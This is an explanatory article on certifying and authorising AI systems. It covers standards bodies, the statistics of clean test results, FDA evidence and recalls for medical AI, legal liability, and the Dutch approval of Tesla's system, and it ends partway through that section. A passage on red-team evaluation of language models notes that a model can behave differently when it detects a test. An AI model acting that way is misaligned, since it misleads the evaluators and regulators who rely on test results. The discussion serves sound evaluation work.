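# Certifying AI systems against technical standards: methods, limits and accountability

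## What certification is and how much a test can prove

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Buyers and regulators rely on it where they cannot easily check for themselves, as with the wiring of an appliance or the safety of a toy. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also hard to check. A hospital, for example, can see what a scan-reading program puts out but has no quick way to learn how often the program is wrong. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which covers any way of showing that something meets stated requirements, including tests, inspections and a company's own declaration. Much of what people loosely call AI certification is another form of conformity assessment, such as a regulator's authorisation before sale or an audit required by law.

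The value of any of these procedures depends on who did the checking, what they checked and how large the test was. The effect of the test's size can be calculated with fairly simple arithmetic.

### Who does what

A standards organisation writes technical standards, which are documents that set out requirements or test methods. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification, so "ISO certified" is at best shorthand for a certificate that someone else issued against an ISO standard.

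The provider, the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, assembles the evidence. An assessor examines the system and the evidence. In the European Union, an assessor that a member state has designated to check products before sale is called a "notified body", and is often a private firm. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or DAkkS in Germany, checks that the assessor is competent and impartial. The regulator enforces the underlying law with fines or orders to take a product off the market.

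CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) divides conformity assessment into five levels, each with its own standards, from the accreditation body at level 1 to the product or organisation under assessment at level 5. No higher level checks the accreditation bodies. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that they attest to their own compliance with the standard that governs them, though staff of similar bodies may also review one another.

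Specialists do not fully agree on whether a certifier needs accreditation. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, states that only accredited bodies may certify. Both work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body. Under ISO's guidance, accreditation is not compulsory, and a certifier without it may still be reputable. A buyer therefore cannot assume that anyone has checked the certifier that issued a certificate.

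### Checking the product or checking the company

The provider of an AI system, a customer, or a body independent of both can assess the system. Only the independent body's statement counts as certification. The provider's own statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps describe it as the usual choice where a faulty product would do little harm, or where officials have adequate penalties and a way to remove bad products from sale.

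Testing can be as rigorous under self-assessment as under independent assessment, since the same laboratory may run the same tests for both. In the field's terminology, a test only produces information, which someone must then use to decide whether the system meets the standard. An independent assessor makes that decision without a stake in the sale.

The meaning of a certificate depends on what was assessed. A product certificate, issued under ISO/IEC 17065, covers a particular system. A management-system certificate covers whether an organisation has policies for data, testing, monitoring and complaints, and whether it follows them. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main management-system standard for AI. A company can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell a model with a poor error rate, because the auditor does not attest to the model's error rate.

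Kuch and Kirmes nevertheless regard management-system certificates as the only "trust anchor" for complex models whose inner workings nobody can read, such as deep neural networks. They argue that there are no agreed scientific methods yet for measuring some of the relevant properties, so an assessor has to look at how the company controls the system's inputs, outputs and conditions of use. Medical-device assessors in Europe had already taken a similar approach to software. CEN-CENELEC reports that under the EU's former device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to submit their full quality system for assessment, because nobody can test software exhaustively.

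This is a good argument for checking the company as well as the product, but a weaker one for checking the company alone, since sound procedures make a good model more likely without showing how good it is. A management-system audit can also cover what happens after the sale, which a single test cannot. Assessors call their repeat checks surveillance, and these matter more than usual for AI. With kettles, surveillance catches manufacturing faults such as a bad batch or a cheaper component. Copies of a program are identical, so surveillance of AI has to catch changes in the software and in the people who use it.

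### What a standard can require

Carnahan and Phelps use a water pipe to illustrate the choice between two kinds of standard. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and leaves the material to the manufacturer. Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance standards where possible. For AI there is often little alternative, since an assessor can learn almost nothing from a list of the millions of numbers inside a model.

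For accuracy, a standard can set a maximum error rate for a stated population. For example, "flags no more than 5% of healthy adults who attend routine screening" specifies the kind of error (here the false positive rate, the share of healthy people the system wrongly flags), the population and the limit. "95% accurate" is not yet a requirement because it leaves out the kind of error and the population. Most such systems produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which it counts as a positive result. With a lower threshold, the system detects more disease but also wrongly flags more healthy people.

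A standard can address bias by limiting how much a stated measure may differ between groups. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 4% of women and 6% of men. The gap is two percentage points, and the men's rate is 1.5 times the women's. The same tool would pass a rule that permits a gap of up to three points and fail a rule that permits a ratio of up to 1.25. Measures of bias can also conflict, so a provider cannot always satisfy them all.

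An explainability requirement has to specify who the explanation is for. It might require a bank to give a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, or a device maker to show a radiologist which part of an image produced the result. It also has to set limits for the number of reasons, their faithfulness to the model's actual workings, and the share of readers who must understand them. A committee could require that nine out of ten operators in a trial recognise when to override the system, but it could as easily choose eight out of ten.

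Somebody must choose each of these numbers, and a general AI standard is a poor place to do it. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a share of missed cases acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the methods and separate documents for each sector to set the limits. The choice has legal weight in the EU, where a product that meets an officially cited standard is presumed to meet the matching law. Kuch and Kirmes report that the field still lacks both objective measures and limits for bias in data and for robustness (how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs).

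### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the committee has chosen its number and the system passes without a single error. How low must the true failure rate be?

Call that rate p and the number of test cases n. The system gets any one case right with probability 1 − p, and gets all n right with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean result is possible even for a bad system, only less and less likely as p grows. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The boundary is the p that solves

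(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better for small tests. Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials without a failure: 29 for a limit below 10%, 299 for one below 1%, and 2,995 for one below 0.1%.

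Drug-safety specialists also use the rule for side effects that no trial participant suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of their methods, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as one sex or one age band. A reassuring overall test result can fail to hold within a subgroup.

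Suppose a system has no failures in a test of 900 cases, 45 of which are people from one group. The result rules out a failure rate above 3/900, or about 0.33%, for the test population as a whole. For the group, it rules out only a rate above about 6.4%, by the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/45). (The shortcut 3/45 gives 6.7%, a little too high at this size.) A single failure would raise both limits considerably.

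| Cases | Failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 900 (everyone) | 0 | 0.33% |
| 900 (everyone) | 1 | 0.53% |
| 45 (the group) | 0 | 6.4% |
| 45 (the group) | 1 | 10.1% |

To bring the group's limit down to 0.33%, the assessor needs 900 clean cases from that group. If the group makes up 5% of the people who turn up for testing, the assessor has to test 18,000 people or recruit from the group deliberately. Each limit also has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so across ten separate groups, the chance that at least one limit is too low can approach 40%.

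The 95% means that a system whose true failure rate is above the limit would pass the test without a failure less than one time in twenty. It is easy to misread as the probability that the system is safe. A system that meets the standard can also fail the test. If a standard allows a 1% failure rate and the assessor requires 299 cases without a failure, a system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only about 22% of the time.

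A larger test that allows some failures is fairer than one that allows none. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI within stated operating conditions, considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted one, and limits the chances of both passing a bad system and failing a good one. With a 1% limit, for instance, an assessor could run 2,000 cases and accept up to 12 failures. A system at the 1% limit would then pass about 4% of the time, and one at 0.5% about 79% of the time. This requires nearly seven times as many cases as a test that allows no failures.

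Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million by this method takes about three million trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. That limit is useful for common harms but nearly worthless for rare ones. If the question is whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, the clean result is only weak evidence for the lower rate, because it multiplies the odds of the higher one by 0.77.

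Kaur points to a way of getting more evidence from fewer trials. If a skilled attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. This calculation requires knowing both percentages, and Kaur's are illustrative. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a model is safe.

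Published AI tests often come without such limits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on AI benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models). Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### When the formula holds

The rule of three needs independent trials, an unchanged system, and test conditions that match use. AI systems strain all of these.

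Trials are independent when knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Suppose the 900 cases are scans from 90 patients, ten each. If the system tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to 90 independent trials than 900, and the limit moves from 0.33% towards 3.3%. Near-identical prompts to a language model have the same effect. An assessor who counts each of these scans or prompts as a separate trial will overstate the evidence, perhaps by a lot.

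The system must also stay the same. Bisconti and Galisai note that providers update models frequently, and that the data a model receives in use drift away from the test data. Applied strictly, the formula resets n to zero after every update. Srivastava (2026) suggests a less drastic approach in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems. Each piece of evidence is tied to a configuration (the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and data) and given an expiry date, and a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. That seems sensible, but someone must still judge what a change affects, and Srivastava states that nobody has yet validated the method in practice.

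Matching test conditions to actual use is probably the hardest of these to achieve. In the 900-case test, the group supplied 5% of the cases. If the system fails in 6.4% of the group's cases and in no others, it has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. If the group makes up 30% of users, the failure rate in service would be about 1.9%, nearly six times the limit the test appeared to establish.

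A NIST publication of February 2026 distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, benchmark accuracy describes performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy estimates performance across the broader population of similar questions. That population may still differ from what real users ask. Kaur adds that a model, unlike a kettle, can behave differently when it detects a test, in which case more questions of the same kind will not help.

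### Is AI assurance ready for certification?

In 2025 the British government considered building a certification system on these foundations and decided it was too early. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 3 September 2025, covers "assurance", by which it means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. The department counted more than 524 companies selling assurance in the UK, in a market worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and found the quality of what they sell unclear.

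The roadmap weighed three remedies: certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying the processes they use (a bias audit, for example), and accrediting their firms. It concluded that, for process certification and accreditation, the market is "not yet mature enough to fully realise their potential benefits". This conclusion is about assessors. The roadmap did not cover certification of AI products, so it neither endorses nor rejects the idea.

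One reason is that technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what an assessor should hold a system to. DSIT also worried that certifying an audit method now could suggest a consensus that does not exist, and that a certificate would make it harder for a firm to change its method as practice improves. Assessors often cannot get the information they need because the companies they audit fear exposing commercial secrets. Credentials in AI assurance exist, but DSIT found their quality hard to establish, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of them.

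In the near term, DSIT focused on individual practitioners. It planned a consortium to develop a profession with agreed skills, but warned that a regulated professional body might be premature. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by June 2026 BCS, the professional body for IT, was leading the consortium's work on professional standards, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute were working on innovation and measurement. Meanwhile, UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard.

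## Medical AI: authorisation by the US Food and Drug Administration

In the United States, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell AI for diagnosing or treating patients. This is premarket authorisation rather than certification, because the regulator makes the decision. The company designs and pays for the tests, and FDA staff review the results.

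### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most moderate-risk devices go through 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The company usually submits performance test results, often based on stored patient data, and by default it does not have to run a clinical trial.

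De Novo classification is for new types of low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The company submits evidence of technical and clinical performance, and the FDA writes "special controls", a set of requirements for that type of device. Later products can use the device as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from trials. An outside advisory panel reviews the first device of each kind.

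In *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list in September 2026. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) gives the same total and the share authorised through each route.

| Route | Typical device | Main evidence | AI devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a predicate | Comparison with the predicate, performance tests | 1,553 | 96.2% |
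| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, new type | Technical and clinical performance | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 | 1.3% |

Strictly speaking, only 21 of these devices are "FDA-approved", though people use the phrase for all of them. The true total is probably higher than 1,614. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the list is not comprehensive, and staff compile it mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. About three quarters of the entries are in radiology. Mesko found no device on the list that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it might assess such devices, including a form of competency test loosely modelled on the training and evaluation of doctors.

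Substantial equivalence is a comparison with an earlier device, called the predicate, so its value depends on the predicate. In a February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, points out that makers of AI devices have met the FDA's rules by citing predicates with no AI in them. A predicate may also be a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

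### IDx-DR: a trial in family doctors' clinics

IDx-DR is a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is the leading cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, and the developer, IDx, wanted to offer the check at the family doctor's clinic. A staff member photographs both retinas, and within seconds the program reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist. The FDA authorised IDx-DR through De Novo in April 2018. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA had authorised to work without a clinician's interpretation.

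The main evidence came from a trial that IDx funded and designed with advice from the FDA. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report enrolling 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to it and to the results until the trial ended. During the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic images with a different camera. Three expert readers graded these by majority vote, without seeing the program's output.

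An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, about ten percentage points more than in the trial, which took place in real clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower rate in the trial partly to less experienced photographers and partly to a more demanding reference standard.

The trial had preset targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the program flags) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the program clears). Of the 819 participants with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the program flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. Partway through the trial, the researchers began seeking out people with high blood sugar to find enough cases of disease. The published figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come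 from a statistical model that corrects the specificity for this change.

Both figures are above their targets, but the evidence is stronger for specificity than for sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could well be below the 85% target. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less, which it did comfortably. For specificity, even the lower end of the interval, 88.3%, is above the target.

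The extra recruitment may also have inflated the measured sensitivity, because it was meant to bring in more severe cases, which the program rarely missed. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight. The study plan did not correct for this. The program also flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, but by the exact version of the rule of three, that result rules out only a miss rate above about 17%.

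The main analysis excludes 81 of the 900 participants. Eight did not complete the procedures, 40 had no reference grade and 33 got no result from the program. If the program had been wrong about all 40 ungraded participants, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Of the 73 people who completed the procedures but were excluded, 48% had clouded or ungradable lenses, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the excluded group and 28% of the analysed group. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race between the two groups, but in a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand trials.

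Race and sex also had no significant effect on accuracy in the trial. The analysis included 231 Black participants, of whom perhaps 55 had the disease if it was as common among them as in the whole sample. A sensitivity of 87% measured on 55 cases has a confidence interval of roughly 76% to 94%. Only 12 participants were Asian. The trial could have detected a very large difference between groups, but not a moderate one.

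### What the IDx-DR trial leaves open

The authorisation covers one camera, the Topcon NW400. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, describes a smaller consistency study in which three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two NW400s. The program's answers agreed 99.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on which NW400 a clinic buys, but it is not evidence about other models. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the maker ran at eight sites in 2023 when it adapted the system to a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina.

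Results will also vary between clinics, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the trial, where about 24% of the people analysed had the disease, 73% of positive results and 96% of negative results were correct. In a clinic where 10% have it, only about half of the positive results would be correct. A clinic might also take photographs less carefully than the trial sites did, or fail to follow up its referrals. The trial compared diagnoses made at a single visit, so it could not show whether screening saved anyone's sight.

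The program does not screen for other eye diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program flagged five of them. It flagged 13 of the 26 who had changes that can indicate macular degeneration. Both counts are too small to be reliable. Because a patient could easily take "not detected" to mean healthy eyes, the FDA required a warning that IDx-DR does not detect other diseases.

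The FDA's special controls for this type of device are the closest equivalent to a technical standard in this case. They require clinical tests under the expected conditions of use, confidence intervals for each measure, operator training and specific warnings. They forbid treating several images from one patient as independent without a good reason. But they set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so later developers have no fixed figure to meet. The 85% target applied only to this trial. Later products have already used this route. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database records that in 2022 the agency cleared another eye-screening program, AEYE-DS, under the regulation it had created for IDx-DR.

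### Updates and drift

A company normally needs to make a new submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. IDx had to agree a protocol with the FDA for deciding which changes to its algorithm required one. The FDA has since developed a more flexible tool for AI, called the predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without applying again.

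The plan has three parts: a description of the changes; the methods for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company wants to extend an eye-screening program to a second camera. The company would name the camera, say how it will collect new images and retrain the model, and set the minimum sensitivity and specificity for the new version on patients whose data were not used to train it. It would also assess the risks, such as worse results on the original camera. The plan does not cover a new version that falls below the preset minimums.

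Much depends on how strict those limits are and whether the test data are fresh. A company that checks every update against the same images will gradually fit its model to them. The FDA's current guidance on these plans, from August 2025, is not binding. Research cited by IntuitionLabs found that few devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had such a plan.

A change control plan covers changes the company makes, but performance can also drift while the model stays the same. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, describe two causes. The patients can change, for instance when a clinic starts to serve an older population, or the equipment can change, when a hospital replaces a scanner or updates its software. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products authorised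 in Japan, reports that one program for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and that its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers. A hospital that changed scanner supplier could therefore get noticeably different results from the same software.

Drift can be hard to notice. With a screening tool such as IDx-DR, specialists examine the patients it flags, so they can identify false alarms. Patients it clears may not see a specialist for a year or more, so missed cases go unnoticed unless the clinic sends a sample of those it cleared for checking. A draft FDA guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers plan to monitor performance after sale. It is not yet in force, but the agency aims to finalise it during the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI,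 surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### The evidence behind other authorisations

Few AI devices have public evidence as good as IDx-DR's. Windecker and colleagues read the public records of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. They found a clinical performance study in the records of 505 devices (56%). According to the records, 218 devices (24%) had no such study, and the records of the remaining 180 were unclear on this point.

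Of the 505 devices with a study, 41 had a prospective, non-randomised study, in which researchers recruit patients and then test the device on them, and 12 had a randomised trial. These 53 devices are about 6% of all 903. Another 193 had a retrospective study, which used existing records, and 259 had a study whose design was not stated. Results by sex were available for 145 of the 505 devices, and results by age for 117.

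Information on race is also scarce. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a 2026 review of radiology products, covers 545 validation studies from a medical database and a product register. Only 83 reported performance separately by age, sex, or race or ethnicity, and six of those did not give the number of patients in each group. Without that number, a reader cannot tell whether equal scores reflect equal performance or too few patients to show a difference.

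In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and a publication database for each AI device authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

These figures probably understate the testing that companies did. The FDA's public summaries leave out most of what an application may contain, so a study missing from a summary may still be in the confidential file. A trial with deaths as the endpoint would also be excessive for some devices, such as a program that sharpens an image. But hospitals have to choose between products using the public evidence, which for many products lacks even a sensitivity figure. In its draft guidance of January 2025,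 the FDA recommends validation data that represent the intended patients, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

The FDA also needs qualified people to review confidential evidence. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the unit that tested imaging software had left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The US health department, which oversees the FDA, replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other devices and is still recruiting specialists.

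### Do untested devices fail more often?

Recalls offer one way to check whether thin evidence matters. In the US, a recall can mean a correction, such as a software fix, as well as removal from use. In a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, and found 182 events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events.

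Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, period of clearance and medical specialty. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly might explain the second result, though they did not test this.

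In the same study, 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. This comparison concerns how early the recalls came, although Reuters reported it as twice the recall rate. The difference is also partly due to the devices' age. A device cleared in 2023 could not have had a recall in its fourth year by November 2024, and many AI devices were that new. In the study's survival analysis, which allows for differences in follow-up, 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 6.5% within three.

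The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), supports the general pattern but makes the link between recalls and missing evidence look weaker. It followed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues and found recalls for 43 of them. The makers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose records were unclear.

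Much of this difference may come from hardware, since a device such as a scanner can fail in many ways unrelated to AI. Makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for this and other features. For devices with unclear records, the estimated risk of recall at any given time was 1.39 times that of devices with a clinical study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. For one typical combined product, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the intervals around these estimates overlap heavily. This evidence suggests that devices without clinical studies probably have more recalls, but the effect could be small.

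### TruDi and adverse-event reports

Reuters looked at injuries and malfunctions as well as recalls. Its main case was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi in 2021. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

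TruDi had been on the market for about three years before that change, and in that time the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

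Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon in June 2022, which led to damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Donna Fernihough alleges a similar injury in May 2023, with the same surgeon. She also claims that Acclarent set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing the kind of error and the test conditions. The surgeon had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024. His lawyer declined to comment.

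Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI.

Integra is right about the limits of the reports. The FDA cautions that they often lack detail, that several may describe one incident and that they cannot establish blame on their own. The rise from eight reports to 100 is striking, but without the number of operations in each period, nobody can tell whether the injury rate rose. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, that would explain most of the increase. Doctors may also report more problems once they have heard of others. But many incidents never reach the FDA, so a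 low count would not have shown that the system was safe. The reports justify an investigation, which would need the software logs, the scans and the surgeon's account of each operation.

Similar problems affect Reuters' wider count. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about listed AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, was labelling fetal structures wrongly. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate any safety issue. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one such event, and that some of the other reports came from problems in displaying the data. Its conclusions may well be correct, but Medtronic was judging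 its own product and declined to explain each incident in full.

### Who can be sued

An injured patient can try to sue the manufacturer under state law, and how the device reached the market then matters a great deal. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury's award for a bad design can amount to such a requirement, so manufacturers argue that the federal law blocks, or pre-empts, the claim.

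In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court allowed Lora Lohr to pursue her claims over an implanted pacemaker that had reached the market through 510(k) and then failed. The Court reasoned that the FDA's 510(k) review had compared the pacemaker with an older device and had not required any particular design. It also found the federal rules on manufacturing and labelling too general to displace state law. The Court noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review and about 1,200 on a premarket approval.

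Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) concerned a catheter with premarket approval that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation. The FDA had reviewed the specific design and label, and the manufacturer could not depart from them without permission. The Court held that the approved design and label were federal requirements for that device, and that they barred claims holding the manufacturer to a different standard. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer breaches the federal requirements, for example by not building the device as approved.

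By IntuitionLabs' count, 96.2% of listed AI devices fall under Lohr and 1.3% under Riegel. The position of De Novo devices such as IDx-DR is less certain because neither ruling decides it, and Congress created that route in 1997, after Lohr. A manufacturer could argue that special controls are specific federal requirements, and a patient could answer that these controls leave most of the design open.

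There is a reasonable case for the Riegel rule, because a jury sees the injured patient but not the people the device helped, while the FDA is supposed to weigh both. The rule also leaves patients with the weakest claims over the riskiest devices, even if evidence of a flaw emerges only after approval. Patients can rarely sue the FDA instead, because federal law protects agencies from claims over decisions that involve judgement.

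Under Lohr a patient may bring a claim but still has to prove it, usually by showing that the product was defective or its warnings inadequate, and that this caused the injury. With AI, the patient may need to establish which software version was running, what it displayed and whether the surgeon relied on it. American courts have not settled whether software on its own counts as a "product" under the strictest liability rules, whereas the EU's new liability law explicitly says that it does.

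Malpractice law requires the treating doctor to act as a reasonably competent colleague would, and FDA authorisation of a device does not establish whether the doctor did so. A surgeon who trusts a navigation screen despite clear signs that it is wrong may be negligent, as may a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning without looking. In most states, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If the label was adequate and the doctor ignored it, the patient has a weaker claim against the manufacturer and a stronger one against the doctor. Riegel's doctor used the catheter in a kind of artery the label advised against and inflated it beyond the pressure stated on the label.

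Doctors may legally use an authorised device outside its label, but doing so increases their risk. A clinic that ran IDx-DR on images from another camera, or relied on it to rule out glaucoma, would struggle to defend that choice. Even when using the device within its label, a clinic must promptly refer patients with a positive result, and retest or refer those for whom the program gives no result.

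IDx-DR reads retinal images without a doctor's interpretation. According to Healthcare Brew, the American Medical Association's guidance is that AI should not operate without oversight by a human professional, but a family doctor cannot check a retinal diagnosis. The maker of IDx-DR has responded by accepting liability in its contracts, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, describes as exceptional. Such a contract can move the cost of a wrong reading from the clinic to the company. A patient can still sue the doctor, however, and how much the contract protects the doctor depends on its terms and on the company's ability to pay.

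## Driver assistance: the Dutch approval of Tesla's system

Tesla's driver-assistance system divides work and responsibility differently from IDx-DR. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch it constantly and is responsible for what it does. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first regulator in the EU to approve it. At the time, Tesla called the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, but has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

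RDW's decision is a type approval, which covers every vehicle built to the approved design. The authority issues about 50,000 of these a year for vehicles and components. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are on the road.

### An exemption from the existing rules

UN Regulation 171, which the EU applies, sets requirements for "driver control assistance systems". These systems steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains how Tesla's system, FSD Supervised, departs from the current rules. Drivers must normally keep their hands on the wheel, although authorities can already approve hands-off systems for motorways. FSD Supervised also allows hands-off driving on city streets and country roads. It can match its speed to other traffic when it cannot reliably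 determine the speed limit. It works as a single end-to-end system, whereas the rules were written for separate functions that handle separate tasks.

Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 lets a manufacturer seek approval for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it provides at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection. A national authority can then grant provisional approval for its own territory, and other member states may accept that approval. According to RDW, Ford used Article 39 for BlueCruise, its hands-off motorway system.

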